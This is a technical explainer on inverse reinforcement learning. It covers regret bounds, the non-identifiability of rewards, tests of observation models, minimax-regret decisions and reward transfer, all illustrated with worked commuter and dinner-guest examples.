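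However, setting the penalty requires knowing r. A sample of 10,000 choices from the reference policy would almost certainly not include the third option. The two rewards would then agree perfectly in the sample, so the estimate of r would be 1 and the penalty would be zero.

### What poor coverage costs

Lee and colleagues also calculated how regret depends on *coverage*, which measures how well the data represent a policy's actions. For a policy that takes one action in each situation, the coverage coefficient C is the average of 1 divided by that action's probability in the data. If the data contain the best action one time in a hundred, C is 100, so a high C means poor coverage.

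Let ε be the mean squared error of the best reward function that the learner can represent, with rewards between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues proved that for every learner there is a problem in which its expected regret is at least

(1/48) × [ √(C ε) + √(C log₂|F| / N) ]

where |F| is the number of reward functions the learner considers and N is the number of observations. More data shrink the second term but not the first. The theorem requires C to be at least 2 and ε to be at most 1/(32C).

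Suppose ε is 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. Then √(C ε) is 0.1 when C = 100, ten times the typical error, and 0.02 when C = 4.

The factor of 1/48 reduces the guaranteed loss to 0.002 when C = 100, but the loss is larger in the problem constructed in the proof. In half of all situations, the rare action is better or worse than the common one by 0.14, while the learner's reward functions all treat the two as equal. Because there are so many situations, the data contain the rare action only about once in each, which is too little to tell which action is better. The proof shows that the expected regret here is at least 0.018. Under stronger assumptions, Lee and colleagues also give an upper bound of about 0.28 for this case, with the same dependence on C and ε.

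*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) had already proved a similar bound for language models. It studied methods that generate several answers and use an inferred reward to choose one. Whatever the method, the worst-case regret is at least a quarter of √(C ε), where ε is now the mean squared error of the inferred reward. For the same numbers, this lower bound is 0.025. In the paper's experiments on school maths problems, choosing the highest-scoring of N answers at first improved accuracy as N grew, but then reduced it. A version with a χ² penalty did not show this decline.

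Sriraman and Block are more optimistic because they judge a method by how often its answer beats an ordinary one. By that standard, choosing the best of N answers is optimal if N is well chosen and the inferred reward orders most pairs correctly. They also show that a low rate of wrongly ordered pairs does not guarantee a small loss in average reward. The choice of standard matters most when failures are rare but severe, because by theirs a disastrous answer counts as only one lost comparison.

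Benchmarks for language-model rewards mostly measure how often a reward puts two answers in the right order. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder benchmark, reports a high correlation, so a benchmark can be useful for comparing rewards. However, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that accuracy can be misleading when the benchmark's answers differ from the ones the model produces during training.

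### When nobody knows the true reward

With real people, researchers usually have only the behaviour. They can check how well the assumed model fits it, but fit by itself proves nothing. The logarithmic reward already showed this for the maximal causal entropy model. For the Boltzmann-rational model, take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and set

Q(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s)

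R_h(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ max_b Q(S', b) ]

The second line makes Q the optimal value function for R_h. Putting Q into the Boltzmann formula then gives exactly π for every β.

Suppose the commuter rolls a die each morning, takes the bus if it lands on one and otherwise walks. At β = 2, rewards of −0.90 for the bus and −0.09 for walking from home fit this behaviour perfectly. They also predict next year's choices as well as possible. But the die determined these choices, so they contain no information about what the commuter prefers.

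In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what a learner can infer if it knows neither the reward nor the observation model. They call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a *planner*. The learner sees the person's policy and must find a planner and a reward that together produce it.

Any reward at all will do, because the planner could be a rule that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Here are some pairs that explain a commuter who always takes the bus:

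| Planner | Reward | Best policy from home under that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises return | −1 for a bus ride, −2 for walking | Take the bus |
| Takes the bus regardless of reward | 0 for everything | Anything |
| Maximises immediate reward | 1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Take the bus |
| Minimises immediate reward | −1 for whatever the commuter does, 0 for anything else | Walk |
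| Minimises return | 1 for a bus ride, 2 for walking | Walk |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The last pair reverses the sign of both the true planner and the true reward, and the two changes cancel out. If the first pair is the true one, someone who acts on the last pair has a normalised regret of 1.

Without assumptions about the planner, no policy can guarantee low regret. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that every policy has at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. For example, with two options and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest regret from a single choice is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, while always choosing the same option risks a regret of 2.

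Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help identify the true reward. Any planner and reward that explain the behaviour can be used to compute the policy, and a short program can turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so those pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. The true pair is probably more complicated, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the true one, so simplicity can hardly distinguish them.

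This part of the argument is less rigorous than the rest, because it depends on which programming language one uses to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture the claim about the true pair. But the reversed pair still shows that observing the person in more environments is not a complete solution. In every environment, someone who minimises the negative of the true reward behaves exactly like someone who maximises the true reward.

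### Assumptions that make testing possible

People constantly infer one another's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* because observation alone cannot establish them. One such assumption is that people generally try to get what they want, which rules out the reversed pair, where a person wants the opposite of what they pursue.

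Other assumptions lead to testable predictions. One is that the same reward and the same β apply every day and in every environment. Another is that people use the same planner to pursue their own goals as they do to pursue a goal set by the researcher. Researchers can then pay people to reach known goals in a game, fit the observation model to half of the games and test it on the rest. They still have to assume that the model also applies to ordinary life.

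Partial knowledge of the reward also helps. In medicine, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using historical outcomes to fix the average reward of standard care. The inferred reward must then agree with any outcomes the learner did not use.

### Checks on behaviour

A simple check is to change the options. Under the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 2, the commuter takes the bus three times as often as walking. If the company adds a second, identical bus line, the model predicts that the commuter will take a bus six times as often as walking, or on 86 per cent of mornings. A commuter who doesn't distinguish between the lines will probably keep taking a bus on 75 per cent of mornings. A hundred mornings would usually be enough to tell these figures apart. If the share stays at 75 per cent, the model is wrong, although its conclusion that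 the bus is better may still be right.

Changing the environment works similarly. If there are ten states with three actions each, and the reward depends only on the state and action, the reward function consists of 30 numbers. A policy in one environment supplies only 20 independent probabilities, so the Boltzmann-rational model can always fit them. Policies in two environments supply 40, and for most pairs of policies, no single reward explains both.

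This test checks whether any single reward explains both policies. If one feasible reward from the first environment predicts badly in the second, that is not enough to reject the model, because feasible rewards can lead to different predictions there even when the model is right.

Restricting the form of the reward makes it possible to test it in a single environment. Suppose a traveller's reward depends only on travel time and the number of changes, with a fixed weight for each. If the learner knows β and observes many choices between each of 20 pairs of routes, it must fit 20 choice probabilities with two weights. No two weights will fit a traveller who accepts 10 extra minutes to avoid a change on short trips but 30 on long ones. This failure does not show whether the list of features or the observation model is wrong.

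Held-out choices can also reveal habits if researchers look at their order. A Boltzmann-rational commuter who takes the bus on 75 per cent of mornings should make the same choice on two successive mornings 62.5 per cent of the time. Someone who takes the bus for three weeks and then walks for one also takes the bus on 75 per cent of mornings, but repeats the previous day's choice almost every time.

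Finally, researchers can show people the policy that the inferred reward produces and ask whether they approve. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this check is weaker when the reward came from human approval, because an evaluator who overlooked something during training will probably overlook it again.

### Repeating the inference under other assumptions

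The discount rate, the transition probabilities and the options the person considered are often uncertain. Researchers can repeat the inference over a plausible range of each and see whether the recommended policy changes.

Suppose a learner knows that walking has a reward of −2 and that β is 2, and sees the commuter take the bus on 75 per cent of mornings. The bus company will soon introduce a timetable under which fewer buses get through. The table shows the bus's advantage over walking under two possible timetables. Initially, the learner assumes that 75 per cent of buses got through in the past and that the discount rate is 0.9.

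| Change to the learner's assumptions | Advantage of the bus if 60% get through | Advantage if 45% get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 80% of buses got through in the past | 0.19 | −0.08 |
| The discount rate is 0.95 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Luggage made walking impossible on a fifth of mornings | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| All three | 0.01 | −0.27 |

Taking the bus is still slightly better after all these changes if 60 per cent of buses get through, but if only 45 per cent do, any one of the changes makes walking better. The result also depends on β, because the known reward for walking fixes the scale. With all three changes and a β of 3, walking is better under both timetables.

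This learner has only one unknown reward, so each set of assumptions gives one answer. With more unknowns, researchers have to search the whole feasible set for each set of assumptions to find rewards that would change the recommendation. Otherwise, the recommendation may look stable only because the algorithm picks similar rewards on every run. In the detour example, a learner could keep choosing a reward of about 1 for finishing the detour and miss the feasible rewards that reverse the preference.

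### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with tests that can rule out a method before anyone collects much data. If a failure leads researchers to change the model, they need fresh data for the later steps, because the old data helped them choose the new model.

1. Simulate people who depart from the assumed model in plausible ways, such as by following habits or overlooking options, and calculate the regret. A pass shows that the method tolerates these errors for the simulated rewards. It does not show that real people make only these errors.
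2. Test the observation model on real people in tasks with known rewards. A pass shows that the model describes them when someone else sets the goal, but they may behave differently when the goal is their own.
3. Infer the reward and predict held-out choices, including the order in which they occur. If the rewards are unrestricted, a pass shows only that the learner has described the behaviour well. If they are restricted, it also gives some support to the restriction and the model together.
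4. Look for a single reward that explains behaviour with different options and in different environments. A pass rules out every explanation that predicts something else there. It cannot rule out the reversed pair.
5. Repeat the inference over plausible discount rates, transition probabilities and choice sets, and over β if part of the reward is known. A pass shows that the recommendation does not depend on the exact values within those ranges. If it does, researchers can collect more data or choose the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.
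6. Check how often the data contain the actions that the recommended policy takes. In problems with a single decision, Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a typical reward error of 0.01 can distort the policy's estimated return by up to 0.1 if C is 100, but only by 0.01 if C is 2. Good coverage does not help if the observation model is wrong about common actions.
7. Try the policy on a small scale, and have people judge the results with more time and information than they had when they supplied the original data. A pass shows that the policy has no fault that these people could notice during the trial.

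## Judging a reward by its intended use

Even careful tests usually leave several reward functions that fit the evidence. For someone who has to act, this matters only if those rewards would lead to different decisions in the task at hand. Skalse and Abate suggested a yes-or-no version of this idea. If people will use an inferred reward only to compute one thing, such as the best policy, they can treat two rewards as equivalent whenever both give the same result.

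*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a number instead of a yes-or-no judgment. In its framework, each piece of feedback narrows the set of feasible rewards, and each use of the reward has a *loss* L(R, x), which measures how bad choosing x would be if R were the true reward.

| Use | What someone has to choose | Loss |
|---|---|---|
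| Planning in a given environment | A policy | The best possible return minus the policy's return |
| Judging how much better one plan is than another | A number | The error in that number |
| Imitating a demonstrator | A policy | The difference between the two returns |
| Learning the reward itself | A reward function | Its distance from the true one |

Lazzati and Metelli recommend the choice whose worst loss is smallest:

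choose x to minimise max L(R, x), where the maximum is over all R in the feasible set

As long as the true reward is in the set, the loss can't exceed the resulting minimum. Most algorithms instead pick an arbitrary reward from the set and act as if it were true.

In a small simulation, a driver called Alice can pick up balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road, and values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, and the correct answer is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the rewards that still fitted gave answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so it was still unclear which plan she preferred. Choosing the midpoint, 0.2, limits the possible error to 0.82, compared with 1.64 for an arbitrary reward from the set.

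The number also helps when rewards disagree only slightly. Suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 1, 0) both fit. They have different optimal policies, so the yes-or-no test fails, but always taking the first option loses at most 0.1. Taking the second option one time in eleven lowers the worst loss a little further, to 0.09. (Lazzati and Metelli recommend mixing the two options equally in a case like this, but that would lose half a point under the first reward.)

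### Ordering for an absent guest

Suppose someone has to order fish, steak or soup for a guest who hasn't arrived yet. The guest once rated soup at 0.6 and a platter of half fish and half steak at 0.5, and mentioned loving one half of the platter and hating the other. The rewards (1, 0, 0.6) and (0, 1, 0.6) for fish, steak and soup both fit. Picking one reward and optimising it means ordering fish or steak, which risks a loss of 1. Ordering soup loses 0.4 under either reward, although soup is not the best dish under either.

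Now suppose the guest may have praised the soup only to be polite. This doubt about the observation model adds the reward (1, 0, 0) to the set.

| Order | Loss under (1, 0, 0.6) | Loss under (0, 1, 0.6) | Loss under (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soup | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Fish or steak, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Soup can now lose a whole point. The best guarantee is an expected loss of at most 0.5, from tossing a coin between fish and steak. Adding the reward (0, 1, 0), for a polite guest who loves steak, changes neither figure. The best and worst dishes are 1 point apart under every reward here, so these losses are also normalised regrets.

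The guarantee of 0.5 is only an average over the coin toss, and the guest still gets either the dish they love or the one they hate. Someone who won't order at random has no useful guarantee, because each of the three dishes can lose a full point.

### Minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule of minimising the largest regret in 1951. Abraham Wald had earlier studied the rule of maximising the smallest payoff. Both rules give the same answers in the dinner example. But suppose we add 10 points to every dish under the first reward, which makes it (11, 10, 10.6). We could never detect this constant from the guest's choices. If the only other candidate is (0, 1, 0.6), Wald's rule now recommends steak, because every dish has its smallest payoff under that second reward, and steak scores highest there. The regrets stay the same, so Savage's rule still recommends soup. Regret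 is therefore the better basis when the evidence comes from choices.

Economists often estimate a model and then make whatever decision would be best if the estimate were correct. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, proposed judging such decisions by how they perform in every situation the decision maker thinks possible, including those the model rules out. One measure is the largest regret across these situations.

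His example concerns young offenders in Utah. Judges sent 11 per cent of them to residential confinement, and 23 per cent of those did not offend again within two years, compared with 41 per cent of the others. If judges had chosen sentences at random, these figures would favour confining nobody. But judges may have confined the offenders who were most likely to reoffend. If we assume nothing about how each offender would have fared under the other sentence, the success rate from confining everyone could be up to 45 percentage points lower than from confining nobody, or up to 55 points higher. Minimax regret therefore favours confining everyone, the opposite of the policy favoured if sentencing were random. The two figures are so large and so close that neither policy has much support without further assumptions.

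In reward learning, a possible situation pairs a true reward with a rule that turns it into behaviour. A decision's worst-case loss should therefore cover every pair that someone thinks possible, not just the rewards that fit the behaviour under the assumed model f.

This also helps researchers use the results of repeating an inference under different assumptions. Manski points out that such a sensitivity analysis doesn't determine what to do when the results disagree. In the commute example, when only 45 per cent of buses got through, the advantage of the bus over walking ranged from 0.01 to −0.27, depending on the assumptions. Choosing the bus could therefore lose 0.27, while choosing to walk could lose only 0.01. The commuter should walk unless there is a strong reason to trust the original assumptions.

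### Allowing for imperfect demonstrators

One way to widen the feasible set is to combine the sets from several observation models, as in the dinner example. Another is to assume only a limit t on how much return the demonstrator loses.

A limit on how many points the person's choices lose can keep the true reward in the set when a more specific model would exclude it. For example, the habit of the person behind candidate A leads a Boltzmann-rational learner to infer (2, 3, 0) instead of the true reward, (3, 2, 0). The person's choices lose 0.81 points under the true reward and 0.37 under the inferred one, so a limit of 0.9 keeps both. The limit means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed, because any reward passes if we shrink it enough.

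A limit alone is not much help in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because copying the demonstrator already guarantees a loss of at most t without any inference. Inference becomes useful when there are several demonstrators, because the true reward must satisfy all their limits at once.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the shares of time one demonstrator spends on each state-action pair differ from the truly best policy's by at most δ in total. If that demonstrator's limit is ε, the truly best policy loses at most δ + ε in time-averaged return under every remaining reward. The paper also constructs cases where this bound is arbitrarily small, but a maximum-entropy method and a method based on ranking the demonstrators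 both keep a large error.

However, the bound doesn't make it safe to optimise an arbitrary reward from the set. A reward that is the same for every step always remains in the set because every policy has zero loss under it, so optimising it could lead to any policy. The minimax rule avoids this problem because a reward under which no policy has any loss never affects the worst case.

### Allowing for different transition probabilities

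The demonstrator may also have worked in a different environment. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, studied a learner that finds a policy, and a reward to go with it, by visiting each state as often as the expert did. If the reward depends only on the state, such a learner earns exactly what the expert earned. Its loss is therefore the difference between the best returns in the two environments, which is at most

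γ R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

R_max is again the largest reward in absolute value, and Δ is the largest total difference between the two environments' transition probabilities for any action.

Viano and colleagues' bound is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem that even a tiny error in the transition probabilities can nearly reverse the inferred reward. The bound covers only the loss from imitation in the learner's own environment, where the policy can be good even if the reward would rank other policies badly. It also requires that some policy can match the expert's visits, which is not always possible.

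The bound is loose when future rewards carry a lot of weight. Suppose rewards are between −1 and 1, and one percentage point of probability moves from one outcome to another, so that Δ = 0.02. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.8, while returns can differ by up to 20. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 198, while returns can differ by up to 200.

Imitation can go wrong in an odd way here. Imagine an expert whose robot arm drops one cup in a hundred while putting them on a shelf. The learner's arm never drops anything by accident. To match the expert's results, the learner has to drop one cup in a hundred on purpose. If a cup on the shelf is worth 1 per step from then on and a cup on the floor −1, this loses 0.18 at γ = 0.9. (Viano and colleagues call their bound tight on the basis of this kind of example, but the loss is only a tenth of the bound.)

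Their remedy is to train the learner against an opponent that takes control with probability 1 − α and picks the worst action. If the opponent takes over one time in a hundred, its actions account for all the dropped cups. The learner can then match the expert's record while always aiming for the shelf, and it drops no cups once the opponent is removed.

In simulated grids where up to 20 per cent of the expert's moves were random, the ordinary method did worse as the mismatch grew, while this one stayed close to the best possible result. But the main comparison used the best-performing value of α, which someone without access to the true reward would have to guess. The loss still grows with the mismatch if the opponent is too weak, and the learner becomes slightly too cautious if the opponent is too strong. Viano and colleagues suggest setting 1 − α to half the estimated Δ. Their general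 guarantee for this method is weaker than for the ordinary one because it adds a term for the opponent's strength, so the support for the method comes from the experiments and from examples like the cups.

### Choosing a central reward

Sometimes the output has to be a reward function, for instance because someone else will do the planning. The best choice may then be a reward that does not fit the data. In the original dinner example, giving the planner either feasible reward leads them to order fish or steak. Giving them (0, 0, 1) leads them to order soup, with a loss of at most 0.4, even though the guest's ratings rule that reward out. Lazzati and Metelli give a nearly identical example and remark that earlier work had considered only rewards in the feasible set.

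How much it helps to choose a central reward depends on the loss. If the loss is an ordinary distance, the central reward can at best halve the worst error of an arbitrary choice, as in Alice's case. For planning, a central reward can remove the loss completely. For example, if the demonstrator is known to be optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits their behaviour, but optimising it could lead to the worst policy. A reward that makes the demonstrator's policy the only optimal one also fits, and optimising it in the same environment loses nothing.

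In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the same two researchers minimise the average loss instead of the worst one. This is easier than it sounds. The average loss of a policy is

average of max J_R − average of J_R(π)

The first term does not depend on the policy. Returns are linear in the reward, so the second term is the policy's return under the average reward. Averaging the rewards in the set and then planning once is therefore enough. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss, by contrast, is generally hard to compute.

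For the guest, the average of the two original rewards is (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), so the choice is again soup. Adding (1, 0, 0) with equal weight changes the average to (0.67, 0.33, 0.4) and the choice to fish. Fish loses a third of a point on average, but could lose a whole point.

The answer depends on the weights, and equal weights on rewards can favour some behaviours over others. Suppose someone can go straight to a goal or take a detour that ends with a choice of two paths, and each of the four steps has a reward drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the detour is better 62 per cent of the time, because the person can take the better of the two paths. Weighting rewards equally therefore means assuming that people probably prefer detours. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose weights that make every policy the expert might demonstrate equally likely in advance, and derive a formula for the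 average reward. This removes one bias, but we have no particular reason to think that real people's preferences are distributed this way.

### When the guarantee is void or useless

If the true reward lies outside the widened set, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the guest no longer likes the fish or the steak they rated earlier, and the true reward is (0.1, 0.1, 1). The coin toss then loses 0.9, although its guaranteed worst loss was 0.5, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

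Making the set very wide can leave the guest's ratings with no influence on the order. If the set contains every reward between 0 and 1, the policy with the smallest worst loss is to pick one of the three dishes at random, and that loss is two thirds. If a set has no upper limit on rewards, as under the optimality model, the worst loss may be infinite for every policy.

Under the minimax rule, a single far-fetched reward can also determine the whole decision. The possibility that the guest was being polite rules out soup, even if it is very unlikely. If the guest was polite with probability q, and is equally likely to love fish or steak, soup has an expected loss of 0.4 + 0.6q, which is better than the coin toss when q is below one in six. People who can assign rough probabilities to their doubts should probably use them.

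Lazzati and Metelli describe the choice of assumptions as a trade-off. A stricter assumption, such as that the demonstrator is optimal rather than that its loss is limited, can lower the worst loss that researchers calculate, but it increases a misspecification error that they can't calculate. Lazzati and Metelli accept this as long as the assumption seems realistic enough. Manski is more sceptical of similar compromises in economics and statistics, where researchers often start from strong assumptions and relax them only modestly. Published papers often don't state whether the relaxed assumptions allow for everything the researchers consider possible, and a calculated guarantee is worth much less without that statement.

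### Using a reward in a new environment

So far, the commuter's bus has got through three times in four. Let w, b and k be the rewards for walking from home, taking the bus and walking from the bridge. If β is known, the commuter's choices reveal the total advantage of the bus:

b + 0.25 × 0.9 × k − w = 0.55

They do not reveal b, k and w separately. If every bus ends at the bridge, the advantage becomes b + 0.9k − w, which equals 0.55 + 0.675k. The advantage is 0.55 if the commuter doesn't mind walking from the bridge (k = 0), but −0.8 if k has its true value of −2.

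As Lazzati and Metelli note, this problem affects all three standard models even when they are correct.

The minimax rule can still be used, but its recommendation depends heavily on which values of k seem possible. If k is between −3 and 0, taking the bus could lose up to 1.48 and walking up to 0.55. Taking the bus on 27 per cent of mornings limits the loss to 0.40, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed. If k is between −1 and 0, the rule recommends the bus on 81 per cent of mornings, which is bad advice for this commuter.

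Observing the commuter under a second timetable works much better. If only half of the buses get through, the advantage of the bus is

b + 0.5 × 0.9 × k − w = 0.1

Subtracting this from the first equation gives k = −2, and therefore b − w = 1. The learner can now predict the commuter's choice under any timetable. But the two timetables must differ enough that a small error doesn't shift k much. An error of 0.01 in the difference between the two advantages shifts k by only 0.04 with 75 and 50 per cent, but by 1.1 with 75 and 74 per cent.

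*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how to choose the environments. The learner first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still most uncertain. The loss shrinks at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Environments outside the available set may have a further loss that more data can't remove, because they may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available ones reveal. Experts who don't follow the assumed model also add a loss that more data can't remove.

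Varied environments can also introduce new misspecification. Suppose the commuter hasn't noticed that the timetable has changed, and keeps taking the bus as often as before. The learner then infers an advantage of 0.55 under both timetables and concludes that k = 0. It would recommend the bus even if every bus stopped at the bridge. Waiting until the commuter has had time to adapt would avoid this.

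Some predictions don't require a second environment. Economists who study dynamic choice have shown that the effects of certain changes can be predicted even when the data do not determine people's preferences. Suppose the bus company introduces a fare that lowers the commuter's reward for taking the bus by 0.3 points. The bus's advantage then falls from 0.55 to 0.25, whatever k is. In general, under the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, any two feasible rewards differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Adding the same known amounts to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they still predict the same behaviour.

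The argument does not cover changes in the transition probabilities, or changes that multiply an unknown reward. For example, if a heatwave made the walk from the bridge twice as unpleasant, the effect would depend on k. The argument also doesn't work for the optimality model, under which we can't tell whether the bus was better by more than the fare.

Many policy questions involve changes that are at least partly of the predictable kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car taxes in Denmark, where taxes on new cars had varied too little for economists to use past changes to predict the effect of a cut. Gillingham and co-authors instead estimated people's preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars, combined with a higher fuel tax, would make most citizens better off, raise revenue and reduce emissions.

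Predictions like these require the right scale, so an error that leaves the order of policies unchanged can still make them wrong. If the commuter's β is 2 but the learner assumes 1, it infers an advantage of 1.1 for the bus instead of 0.55. If a fare of 0.8 points is then added, the learner would expect the bus to remain better by 0.3, when walking is actually better by 0.25.
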